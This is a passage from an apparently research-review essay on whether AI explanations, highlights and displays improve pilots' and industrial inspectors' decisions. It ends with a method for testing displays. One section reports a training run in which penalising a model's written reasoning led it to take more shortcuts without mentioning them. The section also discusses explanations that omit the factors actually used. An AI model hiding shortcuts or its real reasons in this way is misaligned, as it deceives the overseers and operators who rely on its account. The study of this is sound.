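| Rejected Hanover because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

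Only the group with recommendations alone differed significantly from the group with the table (p = 0.02, or about 0.04 in a two-sided test). The groups are so small that the differences between the three AI versions are suggestive at best. The combined version does better in the second row than in the first, since as many pilots thought of the traffic with it as with the plain table.

The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table, but this warning was not enough to make them think of traffic. The people pricing houses, by contrast, could see the missing fact. A line about traffic at Hanover might have helped the pilots more than the general warning, but no group was shown one.

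In this scenario, Berlin and some other airports had slightly wet runways, which the system marked in red. Pilots who saw the plain table dismissed the wet runways in a few words or did not mention them. Many of those who saw the highlights also considered the runways safe but found the red hard to ignore, and one said it made him look at Hanover. Showing accurate weather information too prominently therefore pushed some pilots away from a good option.

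In the engine-failure scenario, pilots decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner with the highlights and recommendations than with the plain table. Nearly all of them chose the same airport, so only their speed improved. In the other two scenarios, no AI version was significantly faster than the table.

The pilots viewed the system more favourably than its effect on their decisions would suggest. Thirty of the 32 praised the quick overview, which even the plain table provided, and 14 said the highlights helped them to spot limitations. Seventeen asked what the system had taken into account, such as whether the figure for remaining fuel included the final reserve, and far fewer asked how the AI worked. A pilot who doesn't know whether the reserve is included could repeat the double-counting described earlier, subtracting it a second time and rejecting airports within safe reach.

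None of these experiments isolates the effect of a weather panel, and none involves industrial inspection. All the pilots had the weather data, and only what the system did with it varied. The Mars experiments come closer, but their participants were not experts and saw the weather together with two other facts.

### What extra panels cost

The people who landed the probe reported more mental demand when they saw the conditions, and the task took longer. The published baseline of about three seconds is implausibly short for studying six charts and deciding twice, and may be in the wrong unit, so it is unclear how much longer the task took. Most of the added time came from asking people to mark each chart as good, bad or uncertain. A panel that operators only have to read should therefore take less time than one where they also have to answer questions, though they may also take less notice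 of it.

Too much information can be a problem even when all of it is correct. Six pilots found the amount overwhelming. One gave the example of visibility of 10,000 metres or more, which means only that visibility is not a problem. Some suggested showing only the weather that matters. This would save space, but someone has to decide what matters, and the red mark on the wet runways came from a decision of that kind.

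Operators may also read a panel that appears only in bad weather as an instruction to discount the alarm. If the model already allows for rain, the panel could include a short note, such as "rain included in this estimate", so that the operator doesn't adjust for it again. The demand experiments suggest that such notes can help, although their participants had time to think about each forecast, which a control-room operator may not have.

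## Reasons that change acceptance without improving accuracy

An explanation can make people follow an AI more or less often without helping them tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports an early example. In three studies, Cameron University students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they knew why it might err. Knowing why increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the trust was unwarranted.

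This is useful with a reliable aid, because people who abandon a good aid after a few errors lose its help on everything else. But knowing why an aid sometimes errs does not identify which of its outputs are wrong. Suppose inspectors learn that glare on bare metal can confuse a crack detector. They may then forgive each false alarm because they can explain it. To catch more errors, they would also have to check each photograph for glare and be more suspicious of the alarms where they find it.

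### When people are as good as the AI

Much of the older evidence for showing reasons comes from tasks in which the AI was far better than the people it advised, so they gained just by following it more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight such studies. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI and its explanations, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

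Bansal and colleagues chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 participants online, who either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so they could not earn the bonus by copying its answers.

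In each task, one group worked alone and another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, such as 62.7%. Other groups also saw reasons for the AI's answer, either highlighted words in the reviews or short written arguments for the logic questions. Each group had about 100 people. The last two rows of the table compare people who saw reasons with people who saw only the recommendation and confidence. This is a stricter test than a comparison with people who saw only a recommendation, because the reasons had to add something to the confidence figure.

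| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, in a pilot | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy with reasons | No significant difference (p = 0.24) | No significant difference (p = 0.22) | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Lower | Higher | Lower |

For beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people who worked alone in the main experiment. People who also saw reasons scored 88%. The reasons made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

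Overall accuracy can hide a large effect of this kind. By the accuracy formula given earlier, when an AI is right 84% of the time, a rise of one percentage point in how often operators follow its correct recommendations offsets a drop of 5.25 points in how often they overrule its wrong ones. With an algorithm as accurate as the one at Siemens (97.5%), the same rise offsets a drop of 39 points. Operators at a plant with a very good model could therefore miss most of the model's errors that they used to catch, with no change in average accuracy.

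The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, participants' accuracy was about 5% higher if they saw reasons. Most of those errors were easy for people to spot unaided, and participants learned after every review whether they had been right. One participant stopped taking the AI's advice after following it and getting two answers wrong. Maintenance engineers seldom get such quick feedback. The results for wrong recommendations are less certain than the overall results because the AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each set and seven logic questions.

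Few people seem to have used the reasons to check the AI. Bansal and colleagues coded a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked. Of those who had seen reasons, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Some used the highlights to read faster, which helps if the highlights are good but also means reading less of the text that might contradict them.

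For some groups, one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand instead of using the software's. Among people judging beer reviews, 53% rated the hand-picked highlights as useful, compared with 38% for the software's, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate.

### When people argue with the logic

Reasons can also make people follow an AI too little. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) report a field experiment at a large multinational fashion company, whose employees decide how many of each product to send to each store. The experiment compared two algorithms that recommended quantities, one with explicit rules that employees could examine and one that used patterns in the data and was much harder to interpret. When employees perceived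 a lot of uncertainty, they accepted more recommendations from the less interpretable algorithm and performed better with it.

The researchers then interviewed 14 people at the company, ten of whom made these decisions, and explain the result partly by what they call overconfident troubleshooting. When a recommendation from the rule-based algorithm surprised employees, they went through its logic and tried to correct it, believing that they understood a complex process better than they did. For example, an employee might see that a rule predicts coat sales from recent weeks, remember that one of those weeks was unusually warm, and double the order. The employee has a sensible reason to adjust the order but is guessing at the amount. Employees could not correct the opaque algorithm in this way because they could not see its steps.

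The other part of the explanation is that employees may accept an opaque algorithm more readily if respected colleagues helped to develop and test it. Involving experienced inspectors might also be a cheap way to gain acceptance at a plant, and their knowledge could improve the model. But their approval would not help anyone judge a particular recommendation.

Both explanations come from interviews, and the experiment did not test either directly. The algorithms also differed in more than interpretability. According to MIT Sloan, the opaque one used 16 weeks of data, plus information about promotions and holidays. DeStefano and colleagues say the two performed similarly, so better advice is unlikely to account for the whole difference. But employees who knew that the opaque algorithm allowed for holidays had one less reason to correct it. A cleaner test would use a single algorithm and hide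 its rules from half the employees.

Not all troubleshooting is overconfident. The engineer in the earlier example who knew that a pipe had lost its insulation was right to change the prediction, because the algorithm lacked that fact. Overconfidence is a greater risk when people have no new fact and only disagree with how the algorithm weighs the data it already has. A screen could prompt for a reason whenever someone overrules a recommendation, so that the plant could compare the results of the two kinds of correction.

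People can also overrule an AI because its reason looks improper. In an experiment in Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted words relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their overrulings were no more accurate. In a factory, a defect model's explanation might show a feature weight for "night shift". An inspector could reasonably find this unfair to colleagues and reject the recommendation, although the board may still be defective.

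Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner (2020), in *Transparency and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, varied what people learned about a tool that helped them classify texts, and found that transparency can reduce trust. Together with the camouflage studies, this shows that explaining a system does not always make people trust it more. The effect presumably depends on what the explanation reveals and on whether people have already seen the system fail.

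Explanations may work better when they show the results of decisions rather than the tool's logic. Managers at the fashion retailer Zara often overrode its pricing tool, especially when they had too many recommendations to check. IESE Insight reports that Zara gave managers feedback on the revenue from their decisions and made that feedback easier to interpret. The managers who had overridden the tool most then followed it more. Such feedback lets people compare their judgement with what happened, whereas people shown a list of rules may look for faults in it. A pricing manager sees the revenue within weeks, but an engineer who postpones a pipe inspection may wait years to learn whether that was a mistake.

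### Written reasons from language models

Some maintenance systems, like the one for the Portuguese metro, now give their reasons in sentences. A language model can write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong recommendations, so good writing doesn't show that a recommendation is right.

The logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment approximate this situation well, although people wrote the reasons. For correct answers, one of the researchers condensed textbook explanations to at most two sentences. For wrong answers, the researcher wrote an argument in the same tone and at about the same length. As the table shows, people did worse when they saw an argument for a wrong answer than when they saw only the AI's confidence. Checking an argument also takes more effort than glancing at a highlighted phrase. Among participants who mentioned using the reasons, 17% said they used them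 to check the AI in the review tasks, compared with 2% for the logic questions.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) used reasons written by the language model GPT-4. The 628 participants in the analysis chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people, such as a retired 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI was right on ten of the 14 cases (71.4%).

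Participants given the usual kind of explanation, a paragraph arguing for the AI's choice, were right 58% of the time, compared with about 30% for people without AI. They would have done even better by always copying the AI. When the AI was wrong, people with AI support were right 14% of the time, while people without it were right on 29% of the same cases. With the usual explanation, 58% of answers to these cases matched the AI's wrong recommendation.

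That 58% overstates the AI's influence, because the researchers deliberately gave the AI the mistakes people were most likely to make, and some participants would have chosen the same wrong exercise without it. The drop from 29% to 14% is better evidence of harm, but it can't show how much of the harm came from the fluent text, because no group saw the recommendations without reasons. The follow-up to the Siemens study can't show this either, because its participants made no decisions.

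### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A written reason is faithful if it describes what produced the recommendation. An unfaithful reason can mislead even a careful operator. Suppose a model has learned that photographs from one camera usually show defective boards, and it flags a board because of the camera, but the written reason is a faint mark near a connector. An inspector who finds a faint mark there will feel they have verified the recommendation, although the mark had nothing to do with why the model flagged the board.

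How likely a tool is to give invented reasons depends on how it works. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, a simpler model scored the exercises and determined which considerations favoured each one. GPT-4 only turned these considerations into prose and added small facts, such as that running is good for the heart. This design makes invented reasons less likely but does not eliminate them. One of the researchers read every explanation before the experiment and found that GPT-4 sometimes mixed up whether a person preferred to exercise indoors or outdoors. A plant could not have someone check every explanation this way, as the researchers acknowledge.

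If the language model also makes the recommendation, there is no separate list of considerations to check the text against. Its account of its reasoning is also generated text, and training can change that account separately from the behaviour it describes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but this did not mean that it took fewer. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

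The penalty applied to the model's reasoning rather than to explanations written for operators, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often an inspection tool would give a false reason. But the same mechanism could still apply if a supplier trains a tool to write reasons that inspectors approve of. The tool may learn to leave out factors they dislike, such as the "night shift" weight, while still using them in its recommendations.

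An engineer can partly test whether a stated reason was decisive by changing the fact it cites. If a tool recommends servicing a pump "because discharge pressure is low", the engineer can enter a normal pressure and run the case again. If the recommendation stays the same, pressure was probably not decisive, though a second symptom might also have been enough to justify the service. Photographs are harder to edit for this test than sensor readings.

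### Giving the case for another answer

One remedy for a one-sided argument is to show the other side. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false.

Bansal and colleagues tested an "adaptive" display that highlighted words supporting only the AI's answer when the AI was confident, and also highlighted words for the opposite answer when it was less confident. In each set of reviews, the highlights for the opposite answer appeared on the less confident half, which contained seven of the AI's eight errors. People agreed with the AI less often on that half, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

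Doubt alone is not enough, because the AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews in the less confident half. Someone who rejected all 25 recommendations would have corrected seven errors and made 18 new ones. To benefit from the warning, people also had to judge the doubtful reviews well themselves, and highlights on both sides may not have helped them do that. The AI also made one error in the confident half, where people got no warning.

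Buçinca and colleagues' main proposal is more specific: explain why the AI's choice is better than the one the person was probably going to make. They first trained a model on the choices of people who had no AI, so that it could predict the typical choice for each new case. A second model, trained on the judgements of an exercise scientist, then compared that choice with the AI's. For each consideration i,

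dᵢ = wᵢ · (gᵢ for the AI's choice − gᵢ for the likely choice)

where gᵢ is how well the exercise fits the person in that respect and wᵢ is how much the expert cares about it. The explanation mentions only considerations for which d is not zero. For the retired woman, the AI chose Pilates, and the likely human choice was resistance training. With made-up scores, the comparison might look like this:

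| Consideration | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Building muscle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Suitable intensity | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The text would state that resistance training builds more muscle but Pilates does more for flexibility, and it would leave out intensity. The usual explanation would list everything in favour of Pilates, including points on which the two exercises do not differ.

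Participants also did five cases without AI before the main task and five after it, so that the study could measure what they had learned. The first column of results below adjusts for how well they did beforehand.

| | Later score without AI | Accuracy with AI | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | | |
| Usual explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Contrast with the likely choice | 47% | 56% | 58% |
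| Decide first, then contrast with own choice | 43% | 57% | 59% |

People learned more from the contrast than from the usual explanation (p = 0.02), but they used the AI no better while they had it. The eight-point gain is also modest, at 0.4 of a question out of five, and the researchers did not test whether it lasts. People shown a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise later scored 41%, compared with 47% for those shown a contrast with their predicted choice. This suggests that predicting the person's choice matters, although the difference could be chance (p = 0.09). The comparisons with the group that had no AI are less reliable, because the researchers removed people who scored below 20% from the groups with AI but not from the group without it.

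The contrast was unlikely to expose the AI's errors in this experiment, because whenever the AI's choice was wrong, the alternative on the screen was also wrong and usually less appealing. People might have caught more errors if the alternative had sometimes been correct. Buçinca and colleagues leave that for future work.

For a plant, the learning could matter more than the lack of immediate improvement, since inspectors who understand the task better may catch errors later. But people who habitually weigh other points of view learned more from the contrast than those who do not (52% against 42% on the later cases), so the method might widen differences within a team. It also requires a record of what people choose without AI, which a plant can no longer collect once everyone works with the recommendations on screen. If that record is missing, Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the choice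 established guidelines recommend. They think the method works best with several options, because in a yes-or-no inspection the alternative is obvious.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

The simplest remedy is to ask people for their own decision first. This considerably reduced overreliance in earlier experiments cited by Buçinca and colleagues. In Kunar's mammogram experiment, participants missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared after an unaided search. Asking first made no difference in the exercise experiment (last row of the table).

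Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the explanation was too persuasive because it addressed the participant's own choice and gave reasons why the AI's was better. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately, since no group decided first and then saw the usual explanation. If they are right, a plant that asks inspectors to decide first should avoid then showing them an argument against their decision. Showing only the AI's recommendation, or the evidence for both answers, might preserve more of the benefit.

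Deciding first also has drawbacks. Participants who did so felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI than those who saw the contrast at once. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned, but inspectors who feel constantly corrected may stop using a system if they can. Bansal and colleagues point out that delaying the advice also gives up any time it would have saved. Losing that time is tolerable for a service decision due this week, but less so when a tank is losing pressure.

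A plant could save time by asking inspectors for a first decision only on items the AI has flagged, but they would soon realise that a request meant the AI had judged the item defective. To prevent this, the plant would also have to ask about some unflagged items, chosen at random. This would take more time but would also give the plant a few independent checks of items the AI had passed.

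## Why the results differ, and how a plant can test a display

Heatmaps made the Siemens inspectors more accurate, feature weights made no measurable difference to the Toronto students, and misplaced boxes led the Dresden participants to pass faulty moulds. Researchers pool many experiments in a meta-analysis to find out which result is typical. They put every result on one scale by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

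### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone, in experiments published between 2020 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) made the same comparisons for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse the experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) examined the narrower question of what explanations add to AI advice.

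| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Evidence | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI against people alone | 370 effects, 106 experiments | +0.64 |
| | People with AI against the better of the two alone | The same | −0.23 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with AI against people alone | 1,955 effects, 420 papers | +0.53 |
| | People with AI against the better of the two alone | 171 effects, 54 experiments | −0.35 |
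| Schemmer and colleagues | Advice with explanations against advice alone | 11 comparisons, 999 observations | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Haag | Advice with explanations against advice alone | 68 comparisons, 7,706 participants | +0.09 |

People clearly do better with AI advice than without it, but on average a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. Adding explanations to the advice helps very little. If inspectors' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would raise accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

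The true effect may be even smaller. Haag graded each study's risk of bias and found an effect of 0.05 (not significant) in low-risk studies and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 (p = 0.06). The effect did not differ significantly by type of explanation. It was 0.11 for displays of what the model relied on, such as feature weights and heatmaps, 0.07 for similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the AI to give another answer.

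A display can help even though the average effect is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. The Siemens heatmaps were above that range, with an effect of roughly 1.0 on the same scale (calculated from the confidence interval for balanced accuracy).

The two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues differ on whether explanations help. In the earlier one, people with AI outperformed unaided people by 0.62 in experiments with explanations and 0.65 in those without. In the later one, experiments with explanations showed larger gains (p = 0.002). Both analyses compare different experiments, so the larger gains might come from something else that the experiments with explanations had in common. Vaccaro and colleagues call the later result exploratory. They also left out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which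 excludes much of the software that maintenance teams use.

In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. Few of these 30 were comparable because their displays differed so much. Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from ten comparable experiments that transparency improves performance on average, and had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias. The meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues was more favourable and covered 81 studies, but these were of very different displays.

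### Answers that are easy to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people check the AI's answer. For example, if an AI reports only that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to know whether that is true. If the AI also draws the route, the person only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, some computing problems may take exponentially long to solve, but a proposed solution can be checked quickly.

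Feature weights usually don't offer such a check, because a model can reach a wrong answer from sensible inputs. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that people could tell right AI predictions from wrong ones to some extent, but seeing explanations didn't make them better at it. The AI's accuracy was the best predictor of people's accuracy.

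Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's recommendation. In all five tasks where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, and in those three the recommendation and a confidence figure were enough to produce this result without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the tasks.

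Some checks can confirm the AI's answer but can't disprove it. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. If the bar inside a red box is sound, the box is wrong, but the mould may still have a fault. Choosing between several answers is harder still. Fok and Weld conjecture that someone asked which of three exits is nearest needs to see the shortest route to each. If they are right, a screen that shows only the evidence for a worn bearing will not help a mechanic rule out a misaligned shaft.

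### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) adds that people check an AI's suggestion only if it is worth the effort. In the first experiment, 340 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's route to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

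Drawing the route made little difference to how many wrong suggestions people accepted in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but it reduced the number in mazes of 50 by 50. A small maze takes little more effort to solve than to check, so the drawn route saves almost no effort. Later experiments in the series also fit this account. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more than harder ones, such as a route written out as "left, up, right", and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more.

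A simple version of the trade-off uses four quantities: the chance e that a recommendation is wrong, the chance d that a check reveals the error, the loss L from acting on it, and the cost k of the check. Checking pays when

e × d × L > k

Suppose a wrong recommendation leads to two hours of rework and a check would reveal four errors in five. If the AI errs on one item in ten, a check saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 120 = 9.6 minutes on average, so a five-minute check is worthwhile. If the AI errs on one item in a hundred, the check saves less than a minute and a sensible inspector will skip it. As the model improves, a check has to be quicker to be worthwhile. Inspectors may skip even worthwhile checks, because they spend the five minutes themselves while the plant loses most of the two hours.

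The maze experiments were a very favourable test, since every wrong route contained a visible mistake. A heatmap carries no such guarantee.

### How well this fits the industrial cases

The percentages below run from the group or block without the display to the one with it, except where the table names another comparison.

| Task and display | Could people check it on the spot? | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice overruled |
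|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards, heatmap | Yes, against a faultless board | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Chest X-rays, heatmap | Partly, with no reference image | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| Chocolate moulds (Experiment 2), box | Only the marked bar | Correct box: 67% → 98%. Misplaced box: 71% → 46% | 74% → 71% |
| Hydraulic equipment, feature weights | Yes, after training | No significant change | No significant change |
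| Beer reviews, highlighted words | Only by reading the rest | More often | Less often |
| Incomes and professions, similar cases | Partly, from the AI's past errors | 88%, the same as with feature weights | 44%, against 21% with feature weights |
| Mars landings, site conditions | Partly, against the charts | No significant change | More often |

The explanation fits the results in the last column. People overruled more wrong advice when they could check it against something, such as a reference picture, the AI's past mistakes or the conditions at the landing site. The radiologists and the people reading beer reviews had less to check the advice against, and the display seems to have made them more likely to agree with it instead.

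It also explains the chocolate mould results. Fok and Weld describe two ways an explanation can fail. The AI may be wrong but give a plausible reason, or it may be right but give a wrong reason. The Dresden participants saw the second kind, and their check worked in only one direction. A box that appears only on flagged items also gives people nothing to check when the AI misses a fault.

Several results fit this theory less well. Trained participants in Toronto could spot some of the AI's errors directly from the feature weights, but the weights had no significant effect. Perhaps the weights saved no effort, since the participants' own procedure already gave the right answer. But almost any theory can be defended with an after-the-fact explanation like this, and the experiment was very small.

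Bansal and colleagues' book review results are harder to explain. The highlights were of the same kind as in the beer reviews, yet people caught more of the AI's errors with them, which suggests that the task mattered more than the display. In the third nuclear experiment by Skraaning and Jamieson, operators detected fewer deviations when they had a clear list of completed steps. The account covers the effort of checking what is on the screen, but it barely covers what people stop looking at in the meantime.

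### Other explanations

The best-supported alternative explanation for the differing results is whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, pairs did better than either partner alone when the person was better (effect size +0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. In one set of experiments, people classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with an AI that scored 73%. With an equally accurate AI and the same interface, people looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own score. The difference between these two results did not come from a change in how explanations were displayed.

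Job experience explains less of the difference in results than one might expect. The circuit-board heatmaps helped online workers almost as much as they helped the Siemens inspectors. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between experts and others. The 2026 meta-analysis, however, found that online workers gained less from AI than other people.

Task difficulty partly overlaps with the effort of checking as an explanation, because a display that points to the right place helps more when the search is harder. But misplaced boxes also did more harm in the harder chocolate experiment.

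Time pressure should matter, because someone with five seconds can't complete a ten-second check. The Siemens and Dresden experiments each gave all participants the same time limit, so they can't show how much time pressure matters.

Chance alone may explain some of the disagreement between studies, because several of these experiments contained very few wrong recommendations. Toronto had 48 decisions on wrong recommendations for each display. With 48 independent decisions per group, an experiment would detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of wrong recommendations overruled only about one time in three. This is a reason for a plant to run its own test and to make it large enough.

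### Building a test from known faults and known AI errors

The test needs items whose true condition the plant already knows, such as boards that failed at final inspection, pumps that mechanics later opened, and pipes that someone measured. Engineers run the current model on the records for these items and save its recommendations, including the wrong ones, and any reasons the software produced. Real errors are better than invented ones because staff who make up a bad heatmap tend to make it obviously bad.

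If the archive holds too few errors, engineers can create some by removing a component from a board or entering a false flow reading in a copy of the data. Recorded cases are safest, but if faulty parts go down a real line, they need a tag so that none reaches a customer.

To avoid giving the errors away, Vasconcelos and colleagues drew them in about equal numbers from mazes with short, medium and long solutions and put them in random positions. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it. A plant could use the same procedure to test a display.

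A plant can test a display by showing one group of operators the AI's recommendation alone and another group the same recommendation with the display. Both groups should know how accurate the AI is. Otherwise, the display may seem to improve decisions only because it reassures people about a good model. A plant interested in inspection records or weather would add a group for each.

A computer should assign people to groups, because a supervisor may give the new screen to the keenest inspectors. Haag found that many studies said too little about how they assigned people, or did not check whether the groups were alike at the start. Others removed participants afterwards or did not write an analysis plan in advance. Participants may also talk to each other, which is hard to prevent on a shared shift. The plant should at least write down its main measure and its rules for excluding people before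 anyone sees a result.

To find the harm from misplaced reasons, the test has to keep them separate from the other items:

| Recommendation | Reason on the screen | Right response | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Sound | Follow | Whether good reasons increase use of good advice |
| Correct | Misplaced | Follow | Whether bad reasons spoil good advice |
| Wrong | Plausible | Overrule | Whether the display talks people into errors |
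| Wrong | Visibly faulty | Overrule | Whether people use the display to catch errors |

The group without the display judges the same items, so each row has its own control. Someone has to sort the reasons beforehand without seeing how inspectors responded. The plant also needs to record missed faults, false alarms and time separately.

These scores are suitable for comparing displays but not for appraising individual inspectors. Fok and Weld point out that if a person is correct 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%, an unsure person is right to follow the AI, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They prefer to judge reliance by what the person could reasonably have expected.

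### How many wrong recommendations the test needs

Suppose inspectors overrule 50% of the AI's errors without the display, and the plant would install it if that rose to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise at the usual 5% level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.65. This gives 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 166, and a slightly more exact formula gives 170. These are wrong recommendations, not items. If the AI errs on one item in ten, each group has to judge about 1,700 ordinary items to meet that many. For a model as accurate as the one at Siemens it would be 6,800, which is the main argument for seeding errors.

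However, inspectors who encounter a seeded error on every fifth item become more suspicious than they would be on the line, and by the formula above they have more reason to check. A heavily seeded test can compare two displays, but it can't predict how many errors inspectors will catch in normal work.

The 170 also assumes that every decision is independent. Ten decisions by one careful inspector are not worth as much as one decision by each of ten inspectors. The usual correction multiplies the number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong recommendations each inspector sees and ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are. With ρ = 0.1, an assumed value that a pilot would have to check, the requirements are:

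| Wrong recommendations per inspector | Total per group | Inspectors per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 170 |
| 5 | 238 | 48 |
| 10 | 323 | 33 |
| 20 | 493 | 25 |
| 50 | 1,003 | 21 |

Making sessions longer reduces the number of inspectors needed, but by less each time, and each group needs at least 17 however many items they inspect. Two groups therefore need at least 34 people, which few plants can spare.

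A smaller plant can have each inspector use both screens, on different items and in random order, so that differences between careful and careless people don't affect the comparison. If the display helps everyone about equally, 16 inspectors who each see ten wrong recommendations on each screen would be enough. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, each inspector would check 200 items, which would take under 20 minutes at the pace of the Siemens inspectors. However, what people learn from one screen may carry over to the other, and Haag excluded such experiments for this reason.

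If every inspector judges the same ten AI errors, the result may hold only for those ten, however many inspectors take part. It is better to give each inspector a different selection from a larger pool.

The same test gives much more evidence about correct recommendations, because there are nine for every wrong one. About 1,500 correct recommendations per group are enough to detect a rise from 95% to 97% in how often people follow them. Each group also needs about 100 items where the advice is correct but the display's reason would point to the wrong place, to detect a fall from 90% to 75% in how often people accept that advice. Both numbers need to be higher if each person makes several decisions.

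A display may still be harmful even if a trial finds no significant difference. With 170 wrong recommendations per group and about half of them overruled, the difference between groups in the share overruled has a margin of error of nearly 11 percentage points. Managers who worry more about harm than about missing a benefit should decide before the trial how large a drop in that share they would tolerate, and install the display only if the confidence interval excludes a drop that large.

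### Testing again after some months

People change how they use a screen once it is familiar. In the first week, an inspector may compare every coloured spot with the reference picture. After three months in which the AI was nearly always right, the same inspector may have learned that the comparison rarely reveals a mistake. Or the inspector may have learned which highlights to ignore, and be doing better than at first. A plant can't tell from a single session which of these to expect.

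The repeat test needs new items, since inspectors will remember a strange-looking board, and it needs the current model, whose errors may have changed with an update or a new sensor. It also needs people who have been working without the display, because a fall in caught errors could come from familiarity with the AI rather than from the display. If the plant has already given everyone the display, it can still switch it off for a random set of seeded items and compare those with the rest. That comparison is flawed because inspectors who have come to depend on the display may do worse without it than they did before they had it.
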